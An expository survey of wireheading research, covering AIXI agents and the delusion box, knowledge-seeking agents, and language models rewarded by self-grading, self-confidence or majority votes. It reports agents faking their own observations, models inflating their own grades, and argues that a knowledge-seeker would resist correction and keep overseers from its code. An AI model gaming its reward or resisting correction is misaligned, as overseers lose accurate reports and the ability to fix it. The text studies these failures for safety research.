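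All four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined. Such an agent treats every possible world as a program that takes in actions and puts out observations. It starts with some degree of belief in each program (AIXI favours short ones) and discards a program when its output conflicts with what the agent observes. If $h$ is the history of actions and observations so far, $\rho(h)$ is the total initial belief in the programs that fit it. The agent picks the action that leads to the highest expected value, where the value of a history is

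$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_a \sum_o \rho(o \mid ha)\,v_t(hao)$$

The utility $u(h)$ measures how good the history $h$ is, $w$ sets the weight given to utility at each future step, and the sum averages over what the agent might observe after action $a$. The agents differ only in $u$ and $w$.

| Agent | Utility of a history | When utility counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in the latest observation, from 0 to 1 | Equally at every step up to a fixed horizon |
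| Goal-seeking | 1 at the moment the observations satisfy the goal, otherwise 0 | Half as much with each step of delay |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted the observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Equally at every step up to a fixed horizon |
| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | Only at one fixed distance in the future |

The reward-seeker can program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step. Let $P$ be its degree of belief that the box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects without using the box. If it tries the box, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at least 0 if not. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $\bar r$ if the box exists and at most 1 if not. So

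$$v(\text{box}) \ge P, \qquad v(\text{no box}) \le P\,\bar r + (1-P) = 1 - P\,(1-\bar r)$$

and the agent is certain to use the box once

$$P > 1 - P\,(1-\bar r), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$, the threshold is 1/1.5, or about 0.67. It rises to about 0.91 with $\bar r = 0.9$, because an agent that already does well has less to gain. The calculation makes the worst assumptions about trying the box, so the agent may switch at a lower $P$. If it expected 0.5 per step from honest work whether or not the box existed, it would switch as soon as $P$ passed 0.5. For any $\bar r$ below 1, some level of confidence is enough, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored until it reached that level.

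This agent's observations contain a reward and other information, so it can fake the reward while still receiving the rest. Ring and Orseau compare this with drug use, except that the agent keeps its ability to reason and take in information.

The goal-seeker has to replace what it observes, because its goal is defined by its observations. For example, a robot's goal might be to see a tidy room through its camera for three frames in a row. If tidying and then looking takes ten steps and the box can show the three frames immediately, using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$ to the agent and tidying is worth at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%. It needs less evidence of a box when the real task takes more steps.

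A simple example helps compare the prediction-seeker with the knowledge-seeker. Suppose the agent is sure the box exists, and the world behind it is one of eight equally likely worlds that differ only in the next three observations, each a 0 or a 1. If the agent watches the world, it can expect to predict 1.5 of the three digits correctly. If it programs the box to show three zeros, it will predict all three correctly, so the prediction-seeker uses the box, which hides the real observations from it.

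The knowledge-seeker learns nothing from the same zeros. All eight worlds contain the box and would have produced them, so no world is ruled out, $\rho(h)$ stays at 1 (counting only these eight worlds), and the utility is −1. Watching three real digits leaves only one world and gives a higher utility, −1/8, so the agent watches.

The general arguments have the same form. An ideal predictor makes roughly $-\log \rho(q)$ mistakes before it has learned that it lives in world $q$, because each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by belief. A complicated world has a tiny $\rho(q)$, so learning it takes many mistakes. Learning that there is a box is much easier, since a great many possible worlds have one. The prediction-seeker learns this and then stops the real observations, which would only cause more mistakes. The knowledge-seeker can never push $\rho(h)$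 below its combined belief in all worlds with a box if it only looks at outputs it chose itself. To go lower, it needs to find out which of those worlds it is in.

The intuition, which Orseau gave in a 2013 interview (Muehlhauser's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*), is that an agent can't put new knowledge into its environment because it already knows what it would be putting there. He thought knowledge might be the only non-trivial thing to seek that has this property.

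### What the argument assumes

Ring and Orseau present their claims as "statements" backed by "arguments", which they say are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Their statement about the knowledge-seeker is narrower than the other three because it covers only an agent that already knows which world is real and chooses its actions to produce the history a learner would have found least likely. They expect an agent that still has to learn to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau (2011) proved that, for a class of horizons, the learning agent ends up behaving optimally by its own criterion. Orseau presented it as a fully autonomous agent that requires no teacher.

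The statement is only that the knowledge-seeker will not use the box *consistently*. Some uses are harmless. For example, a program that swaps every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0 loses no information, since the agent can swap them back. But no program for the box can make an observation more informative about the world. This is a general fact about signals, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) also relies on it in studying agents that learn what to value.

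Ring and Orseau also make a larger assumption, that nothing can alter the agent itself. They drop it in the second half of the paper, where the environment can read and overwrite the agent's program. The box gives the reward-seeker the maximum reward as long as its code is intact, so in a simplified case its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only purpose is to survive. The knowledge-seeker does not come to pursue survival alone, because staying intact brings it no new knowledge. But it still has to stop the environment from modifying it, because a modified agent might no longer choose informative actions.

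People who want to correct the agent are part of that environment. A knowledge-seeker that understood its position would have a reason to keep them away from its code, and so to seek independence from correction, whether or not its designers wanted this. Ring and Orseau say the agent behaves "as expected" because it keeps investigating the world. They conclude that it may be the best basis for a general artificial intelligence, but their argument shows only that the agent would not fool itself. Whether people would be safe around it is a separate question, discussed in the debate about curious AI.

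### Surprise and changed beliefs

The 2011 knowledge-seeker has a flaw that Orseau himself pointed out. For each history $h$, $-\log \rho(h)$ is the total surprise of the agent's observations, so an agent that tries to make $\rho(h)$ small seeks surprise. In a deterministic world this is harmless, because an ideal agent can be surprised only if it doesn't yet know which world it is in. In a world with randomness, noise is surprising too. Orseau told Muehlhauser that the agent might stare at a detuned television forever, and that one could well call this self-delusion. If the programs in the delusion box had access to real randomness, the agent would have a reason to fill its own senses with noise.

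Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, changed the definition so that the agent seeks a change in its beliefs. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out the two kinds of agent in a common notation. Let $w_\nu$ be the agent's current belief in hypothesis $\nu$ about the world, and let $\rho$ be its overall prediction, the average of what the hypotheses predict, weighted by those beliefs. A *surprise-seeking* agent (they call it entropy-seeking) has the utility

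$$u(h) = -\rho(h) \quad\text{or}\quad u(h) = -\log \rho(h)$$

and an *information-seeking* agent has

$$u = \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{before}}) - \mathrm{Ent}(w_{\text{after}})$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of the agent's beliefs, a measure of how unsure it is which hypothesis is true. The information-seeker gets utility when an observation makes it less unsure.

The two differ by the noise that can keep a curious agent at a television. For the next observation $o$,

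$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \rho(o)\big] = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, H(\nu) + \sum_\nu w_\nu\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\nu \,\|\, \rho)$$

The left side is the surprise the agent expects, the first sum is the noise, and the second sum is the drop in uncertainty it expects from looking. A surprise-seeker pursues the whole left side, while an information-seeker pursues only the second sum.

Take three coins. The agent knows that one is fair. Another has either two heads or two tails, with equal odds. The last lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, again with equal odds.

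| Coin | Expected surprise, first toss | Expected information, first toss | Expected surprise, second toss | Expected information, second toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| 25% or 75% heads | 1 bit | 0.19 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.14 bits |

Before the first toss, a surprise-seeker that looks only one toss ahead has no preference among the coins. Afterwards it can toss the fair coin for the rest of its life and get 1 bit of surprise each time. An information-seeker begins with the two-headed or two-tailed coin, learns everything about it in one toss, and moves on to the coin with the unknown bias. It never has a reason to toss the fair one. The one-step measure of learning progress rewarded a curious agent for adjusting to whatever random picture had just appeared. The information-seeker avoids this mistake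 because an ideal agent that is sure the coin is fair doesn't change its mind when the coin lands heads.

Orseau and colleagues showed that their agent does not count noise as information and that it avoids actions leading into inescapable traps. Traps show the difference between seeking knowledge and wanting to predict everything, which are easy to confuse. Orseau explained to Muehlhauser that an agent that wants to predict everything might jump into a hole where every future observation is the same, since it would then predict perfectly. The knowledge-seeker places no value on the hole because there is nothing to learn there.

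Aslanides and colleagues tested approximations of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles, one of which gave a reward at random, 75% of the time. None of the knowledge-seekers were designed to seek rewards. In one condition, they were given the layout of the maze and were uncertain only about where the reward tile was. When the surprise-seekers found it, they stayed, because its random rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The information-seeker had nothing more to learn, so it wandered at random and explored slightly more of the maze. In the other condition, the agents also had to learn the layout and the odds of a reward. All of them explored more, and the information-seeker explored considerably more than the others. In one run, it found the reward tile early, moved on, and had seen over 90% of the maze by step 440.

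The two conditions differ in what the researchers allowed the agent to be unsure about. An information-seeker investigates only the questions that its hypotheses leave open. Once those are settled, it has no reason to look further, however much it has missed. The agent learns without an overseer's score, but its designers still decide what counts as knowledge when they write its hypotheses and initial beliefs.

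### Caring about the world instead of the reading

Hibbard thought the knowledge-seeker too specialised to be very useful, since people would want agents that do other things. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposed a way for those agents to avoid the box as well. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, who are out of sight. He is confident that they are resting in the kitchen, and he is content because he judges their happiness by his picture of the world, not by what he sees. A faked image of happy dogs would not help him, and he would avoid it if it stopped him from finding out how they really were.

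An agent of this kind computes utility in two steps. First it finds the most probable model $q$ of the world given its history. Then it works out what that model implies about the parts of the world that matter:

$$q = \arg\max_{q'} P(h \mid q')\,\rho(q'), \qquad u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is a possible history of the world's internal states, including states the agent never observes, and $u_q(h,z)$ is how good the designer considers that history.

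In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly guesses the next position. If it keeps watching, it can be certain on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses the box to set its own view of the switch, it loses track of the actual position and averages 0.5. Changing the view doesn't raise its score because the score depends on the switch's actual position.

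Hibbard's agent and the knowledge-seeker avoid the box for the same reason. Each uses observations as evidence about something else, and an observation the agent wrote itself provides no such evidence. Unlike the knowledge-seeker, which wants evidence for its own sake, Hibbard's agent wants it only as far as it helps. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, his agent places no value on further observation once it has an accurate model.

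The drawback is that somebody has to specify what matters before the agent has learned what the world contains. Hibbard suggests descriptions that the agent can later match to its model, for example that John Smith should be healthy. A description may match nothing, or several things. He admits that the method would fail in an arbitrary environment and that he has two examples instead of a general proof. He expects it to work for machines in the physical world, because their designers know roughly what is in it. This agent is meant to pursue what its designers care about, so it intentionally lacks independence of origin.

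Everitt and Hutter later found the condition that makes Hibbard's argument work. They split the state of the world into an inner state, such as the position on a chessboard, and whatever distortion the agent has applied to its senses. They prove that an agent whose utility depends only on the inner state has no incentive to deceive itself. But because the distortion is also part of the world's state, "the reward that comes out of the box" is a valid utility function of that state, and an agent that maximises it will distort its senses. The agent therefore has to care about the inner state specifically. An agent that learns its values from experience might learn to value the reading instead, since "maximise the reading" always fits the readings it has seen.

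Hibbard also proves that an agent of this general type, whatever its utility function, will never choose to rewrite that function. The proof assumes that nothing outside the agent can read or change its program, and that the agent modifies itself only for a strict gain. Such an agent would therefore keep a mistaken utility function as reliably as a good one.

### Learners with limited computation

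No computer can run the ideal versions of these agents. Ring and Orseau chose them because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for studying the limits of computable agents. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that, for a finite horizon, an ordinary program can approach nearly optimal behaviour for both kinds of knowledge-seeker by repeatedly revising its answer. The answer eventually comes close to the right one, but nobody can tell when that has happened.

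Building such an agent in practice requires severe compromises. Even a 6 by 6 maze with two types of tile has $2^{36}$ possible layouts, about 70 billion, which is too many to list. So Aslanides and colleagues had to write compact sets of hypotheses by hand, and their agents usually planned only six steps ahead.

Limited computation also undermines the reason for avoiding the box. An agent with unlimited computing power can predict what the box will show if it knows the program inside, but a real learner may know the program and still be unable to predict its output. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proves a precise result of this kind for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short seed into a long string of bits. To an observer with a realistic limit on computing time and no access to the seed, a string of $n$ such bits contains almost $n$ bits of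 unpredictable information, even though the program generated it from the short seed alone.

Finzi and colleagues don't discuss delusion boxes, but their result suggests how a limited surprise-seeker could use one. The agent could set the box to use each real observation as a seed and show only the scrambled output. That output would keep surprising it, whereas an unlimited agent could work backwards to the seed and would soon stop being surprised. A limited information-seeker should avoid this trick if it can recognise noise, because the same theorem shows that the scrambled string has almost no structure to learn.

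Another of their findings poses a harder problem for the information-seeker. Computation can create structure that a limited observer has to learn, even when the rules are short and contain no randomness. In Conway's Game of Life, a few rules for switching cells on and off produce patterns that move and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate it all from the rules, but a limited one has to discover the kinds of pattern and how they behave. A limited information-seeker might therefore program its box to run one such world after another, and study them while receiving no input from the real one. What it learned would be true, much as mathematics is, so it would not be faking. But it would have stopped investigating its surroundings, which Ring and Orseau expected a knowledge-seeker never to do.

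An agent defined as an information-seeker also differs from a network trained to seek information. In the formal setting, the box can alter what the agent observes, but not how the agent computes its utility. In a real machine, a program estimates the information gain and stores it as a number, and the update uses whatever number is stored. If a learner stumbles on a way to raise that number, the update will reinforce the behaviour, and the learner will have the same problem as the reward-seeker. Orseau warned Muehlhauser that a real agent's code and memory are not in a safe place outside the world, and that an agent would generally have difficulty noticing changes to its memory.

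## Language models that grade their own answers

When a language model grades its own answers, the reward used to update it is part of its own output, so it may be able to raise that reward without tampering with any code or memory. Researchers have still built training methods on self-grading because judging work is often easier than producing it. For example, most people can recognise a good melody even if they can't write one.

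### Judging and producing

*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea on small language models. Each model had to write a sentence using a few given concepts, such as dog, frisbee, catch and throw. People checked the sentences, and the same model then judged whether each one met the requirement. Models of every size judged correctly more often than they wrote a sentence that met the requirement, and the gap was about 15% for the smaller models.

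Pang and colleagues call the test preliminary, and comparing the judge's accuracy with the model's can mislead. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right. A judge that rejects every answer is correct 60% of the time, so it is more accurate than the model, but training on its verdicts would teach the model nothing. Another judge accepts 28 of the 40 right answers and 30 of the 60 wrong ones. It is correct only 58% of the time, but 48% of the answers it accepts are right, so training the model on those would help.

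Training on a judge's verdicts makes right answers more likely if the judge accepts them more often than wrong ones, and less likely if it accepts them less often. If the judge accepts a share $a$ of right answers and a share $b$ of wrong ones, the difference $a - b$ replaces the reward gap in the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy. The difference is zero for the judge that rejects everything and 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 for the second judge. On a question where the judge shares the model's misconception, it might accept 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and training would then make the model worse. This can happen on many questions even if judging answers is easier than producing them on average.

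In Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, the model answers a question, and a frozen copy of the original model judges the answer. For reasoning problems, the copy gives a reward of 1 if it judges the answer correct and 0 if not. It scores translations and summaries from 1 to 10. On 12 hard reasoning tasks, the method raised the average accuracy of a 780-million-parameter model by 5.6 points. A later journal version, *Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision*, reports a similar rise, from 31.23% to 37.09%, and extends the method to models with up to 3 billion parameters.

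For comparison, Pang and colleagues also trained models with the correct answers as the reward. On counting objects, self-grading raised accuracy from 31.9% to 35.4%, while the correct answers raised it to 42.6%. On judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, self-grading raised accuracy only from 53.2% to 53.5%, while the correct answers raised it to 68.8%. The model could evidently learn the sports task, but its own grades provided almost no useful training signal.

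### Letting the judge learn too

Pang and colleagues wondered whether a frozen judge would remain good enough as the learner improved. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, let the judge change with the learner. They trained Llama 2 70B, Meta's pretrained model, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that matched human rankings. The model then wrote four answers to each new question and graded each from 0 to 5. It was then trained to favour the highest-graded answer over the lowest-graded one. The updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round.

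GPT-4 compared the self-rewarding model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The self-rewarding model won 9.94% of the comparisons before any self-grading, 15.38% after one round and 20.44% after two. Its judging also improved, agreeing with human rankings 78.7% of the time at first, then 80.4% and 81.7%. Yuan and colleagues describe this as a kind of virtuous circle, though they expect it to level off.

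Most of the improvement in judging came from people, however. A model without the grading examples agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. The examples therefore added 13.6 points, and two rounds of self-training added 3. The answers also more than doubled in length, and automatic judges tend to favour long answers. In a small blind test, members of the team preferred the later models too, so length may not explain everything. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell slightly, from 60.3% to 57.7%, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes the existing methods as poor at mathematics. Yuan's team left open whether reward hacking could occur. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees, but for a reward equal to the model's log-probability for its answer, which measures confidence.)

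Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERL*, dropped the human examples and replaced scores with comparisons. Their model, Qwen3-8B from Alibaba, writes four answers to a prompt and compares each of the six possible pairs four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. The reward for an answer is

$$R(\text{answer}) = \frac{\text{comparisons won}}{6 \times 4}$$

with an adjustment for length. The judging earns a reward too, +1 for a verdict that fits the overall ranking and −1 for one that contradicts it. This second reward measures only whether the judge agrees with itself, as in methods that reward a majority vote. A judge that always preferred the answer with more bullet points would score very well.

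After a few dozen training steps, the model's length-corrected win rate on the benchmark Yuan's team had used rose from 52.37% to 59.90%. Two safeguards contributed to this gain. Without position swapping, the judge came to favour whichever answer it saw second, and the win rate reached only 54.01%. Without length control, the average answer in the summarisation training soon passed 1,000 tokens instead of staying near 600. Self-grading corrected neither fault, but Ou and colleagues knew about both from earlier research and designed the training to avoid them.

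They also ran Yuan's method on the same model without its human-written starting data, and the win rate was 51.29%, slightly below that of the untrained model. That fits the suspicion that the human data produced much of the improvement reported in 2024. Other language models scored all the results, which weakens the evidence for SERL itself. Two of them gave similar verdicts in a check on summaries, but both came from OpenAI and could easily share a bias.

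### Full marks for everything

None of these methods lets a model gain by giving every answer full marks. Pang's judge is frozen, so the learner's updates don't change it. In Yuan's method, four answers with the same grade produce no training pair, and in SERL every comparison ranks one answer below another. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, studied a setup without such protection. Their model writes an answer and then a grade between 0 and 1, and the grade is its reward.

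They first prove that a model earns more reward by giving itself full marks than by working honestly. Let $r$ be the highest expected reward for one step of honest work, which is below 1 because the model makes mistakes. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$.

1. A model that gives itself 1 at every step collects $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$. Nothing can collect more, because no reward is above 1.
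2. A model that grades itself honestly now collects at most $r$ in this step. Whatever it does afterwards, the later steps add at most $\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$.
3. The advantage of full marks is therefore at least

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \left(r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma} - r = 1 - r$$

If a model earns at most 0.2 for honest work, it gains at least 0.8 on a single step by giving itself full marks instead. This advantage disappears only when its work already deserves full marks, so the incentive to cheat is greatest on the tasks where the model has most to learn.

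The proof identifies the best behaviour under this reward, but training might not find it. Africa and Ting therefore trained two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. They used REINFORCE, the update rule in the Sydney example, under three conditions. In the first, the reward was an external score. In the second, the model also graded itself, but its grade did not affect the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

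The effect was largest for summaries. With the self-grade as reward, Llama's reward climbed to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05, compared with about 0.20 under the external reward. Grade inflation, which Africa and Ting define as the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92. It was still about 0.55 when the grade didn't affect the reward. Training in that condition doesn't push grades up or down on average, so the model was probably overconfident to begin with. The prompts in these two conditions were identical, so the other 0.37 or so comes from using the grade as the reward.

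The models inflated their grades less where the right answer was clear. On film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 when the self-grade was the reward. When the reward ignored the grade, inflation on both reviews and arithmetic was close to zero or negative. Mistral inflated its grades but kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic, whereas Llama mostly stopped doing the tasks properly. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat good work and inflated grades as two sources of reward. A simpler possibility is that once every answer gets full marks, the reward equals the baseline and the updates shrink to zero, so a model that could already add single digits might just keep that ability.

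The figures for summaries need caution because they measure accuracy by ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words scores badly. If a model fairly rated a decent summary at 0.75 but its ROUGE score was 0.20, the rating would appear inflated by 0.55. Much of the inflation in the ignored-grade condition could therefore come from comparing two scales. The difference between the conditions is more trustworthy, since both used ROUGE. Ou and colleagues give another reason to doubt ROUGE. When they used it as the reward to train a model, the model's summaries lost to SERL's in nearly every comparison that GPT-4o judged. Those summaries were also about a fifth as long as SERL's, which may have counted against them.

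To cheat in this experiment, the model only has to write a high number. It needs no plan, because the update reinforces any high grade it happens to write. Africa and Ting note that larger models might resist this or do it more subtly. They also warn, without having tested it, that a model aware of its situation might inflate grades that don't affect its reward if people use those grades to decide whether to deploy it.

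### Judges that favour their own work

A learner that can't choose its own grade can still raise it by writing answers that the judge overrates. If the judge is another copy of the learner, it may overrate whatever is typical of the learner's answers. Researchers call this *self-preference bias*. It is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to rank its own answer first.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, deal with this by comparing different judges' opinions of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. For each answer, the bias is

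$$D = (\text{average rank from the seven other judges}) - (\text{rank from its own model})$$

A positive $D$ means that the answer's own model placed it closer to first. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight models had a positive score. These are four of them, with average ranks worked out from the published win rates:

| Model | Rank it gave its own answers | Rank other judges gave them | Bias |
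|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 1.7 | about 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | about 1.4 | about 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 1.0 | about 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | about 6.7 | about 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5's bias toward its own answers looks moderate here, but it had little room to be larger because the other judges already ranked those answers second on average. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers near the bottom, though slightly higher than the other judges did.

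Removing the grading criteria left the average bias at 1.26 places, and revealing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. Ansari and colleagues conclude that the judges mostly respond to something in the answers, such as style or preferred kinds of evidence. More objective criteria may not help much either. Ansari and colleagues cite *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) for the finding that the bias persists even with a checklist of yes-or-no questions that have objective answers.

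The physicians' review of these answers is incomplete, so nobody yet knows whether a model or its seven critics judged a given answer more accurately. One would also expect any consistent author to show some self-preference. A doctor who thinks a certain treatment is best will recommend it and prefer answers that recommend it. Even this kind of self-preference is a problem for self-grading, because if the doctor is wrong about the treatment, the grade will be wrong too.

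Other measurements are more mixed. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models compare their own answers with others of about equal quality. They counted how often each model chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, then subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair. Eight models favoured their own work, nine favoured the work of others, and three were close to neutral. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%.

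Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided which answers were equally good, so the result depends on their judgment. A score near zero also doesn't always mean that a model is fair, since Llama-3.2-3B scored almost exactly zero but hardly ever made the same choice after the order of the answers changed. Still, the study is good evidence that a model can be biased against its own answers. Such a judge wouldn't necessarily make a good teacher, because it would undervalue good answers in the learner's usual style.

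### A separate judge with the same weights

Africa and Ting recommend keeping the grade separate from the reward, and their experiment supports this as a remedy for grade inflation. Using a frozen copy of the learner as the judge, as Pang's team did, also puts the grade out of the learner's direct control. However, a judge that starts from the learner's weights has the learner's misconceptions. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a second copy grading its answers will probably accept "Sydney" more often than "Canberra", so $a - b$ is negative and training strengthens the mistake. Running the copy on another computer or preventing the learner from changing it doesn't prevent this.

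Grading answers in a separate conversation may remove a smaller bias. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the researchers attributed to another model. A copy that isn't told where an answer came from should avoid this bias, but the judges in Ansari's study weren't told either, and they still favoured their own answers.

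Judging answers on one criterion at a time can also reduce bias. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased models compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then take a majority vote. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. A familiar style is less able to decide the whole verdict under this method, but the method can't supply a fact that the model doesn't know.

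Another option is to keep training the judge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) warns that feedback from a judge that never improves stops being useful and leads to reward hacking. It describes Meta-Rewarding, in which the model also grades its own grading. The extra grader has the same weights, so it adds no new information. When Ou and colleagues tested this method without human starting data, it reached a win rate of 54.73%, about two percentage points above the untrained model.

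A judge with different weights would be more likely to catch the learner's mistakes, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from several model families. A model from the same family may not be different enough. In their study, judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though that average includes each model's ranking of its own answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges favoured models that behave like them. As a developer makes the judge more independent, the method moves away from self-evaluation and eventually becomes ordinary training with an outside reward model that the developer has chosen.

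Overseers keep much of their influence even when a model grades its own answers. In the methods described here, people trained the starting model, wrote the grading instructions and could stop the training at any time. The wording of the instructions alone can matter a great deal. Before any self-training, Yuan's team gave the same model two different grading prompts, both with a five-point scale. The model's verdicts agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with one prompt and 26.6% with the other.

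## Language models rewarded for confidence or agreement with themselves

A model that grades its own answers can raise its reward by writing a higher grade. Other methods instead compute the reward from the probabilities the model assigns to the words it writes, or from how often its answers to the same question agree. Neither kind of reward requires known correct answers, raters or a separate judge, and both gave impressive results at first.

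### Confidence as the reward

At each step of an answer, a language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If one token gets nearly all of the probability, the model is confident about what comes next. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, reward this confidence, which they measure as *self-certainty*:

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U \,\|\, p_i) = -\frac{1}{|o|\,|V|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\sum_{j=1}^{|V|}\log\big(|V|\,p_i(j)\big)$$

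Here $q$ is the question, $o$ is the answer, and $|o|$ is the answer's length in tokens. $V$ is the vocabulary, $p_i(j)$ is the probability the model gave to token $j$ at step $i$, and $U$ is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50–50 split scores 0, a 90–10 split scores 0.51 and a 99–1 split scores 1.61.

In their method, Intuitor, the model writes seven answers to each question. Each answer's self-certainty $u_i$ is compared with that of the other answers, and the result replaces $r - b$ in the update:

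$$\hat A_i = \frac{u_i - \text{mean}(u_1,\dots,u_7)}{\text{std}(u_1,\dots,u_7)}$$

Training makes the model more likely to give answers with above-average confidence. Zhao and colleagues rewarded confidence because language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar tasks and are more often right when they are confident.

They trained small Qwen models on 7,500 maths problems without the solutions and compared the results with ordinary training on correct answers. These are the scores for the model with 3 billion parameters:

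| Test | Before training | Rewarded for confidence | Rewarded for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 79.2% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| CRUXEval (reasoning about code) | 23.6% | 41.6% | 34.1% |

Rewarding confidence improved performance in maths nearly as much as rewarding correctness, and improved it more in code, which the training problems didn't include. A smaller model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it wrote repetitive nonsense when prompted as a chatbot, so much of that gain probably came from learning to give an orderly answer.

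### Agreement as the reward

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use a vote instead. The model answers the same question many times, and the most common final answer serves as the correct one. If $a_i$ is the final answer of attempt $i$, the reward is

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \text{ is the most common answer among } a_1,\dots,a_N \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing the correct answers. In the main experiments, it wrote 64 answers to each question for the vote and trained on 32 of them.

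Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Models from other families gained less. Llama-3.1-8B's AIME score rose from 4.6% to 10.0%, and Mistral-Nemo's fell from 0.8% to zero.

The trained model's single answers were also better than the original model's majority votes. This is surprising because the model was learning from majority votes. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model votes again throughout training, so its votes improve as it does and the original votes don't limit what it can learn. They wrote optimistically of "unbounded lifelong learning".

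### Why the favourite answer wins

Some of the same researchers later studied the limits of these rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts rewards that need no human labels by their source. An external reward uses something other than the model's outputs and probabilities, such as the next word of a real text or a program that checks solutions. An intrinsic reward measures either the model's confidence, as Intuitor does, or the agreement among its answers, as TTRL does. Some variants group answers by meaning before counting votes, or also ask the model a reworded question.

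He and colleagues argue that all the intrinsic rewards produce *sharpening*, which means that they concentrate the model's probability on the answers it already favoured. Their main derivation uses the majority vote. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the winning answer, and suppose that training includes a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the current model. If training on one vote ran to completion, it would multiply the probability of every solution that ends in the winning answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. After rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one,

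$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

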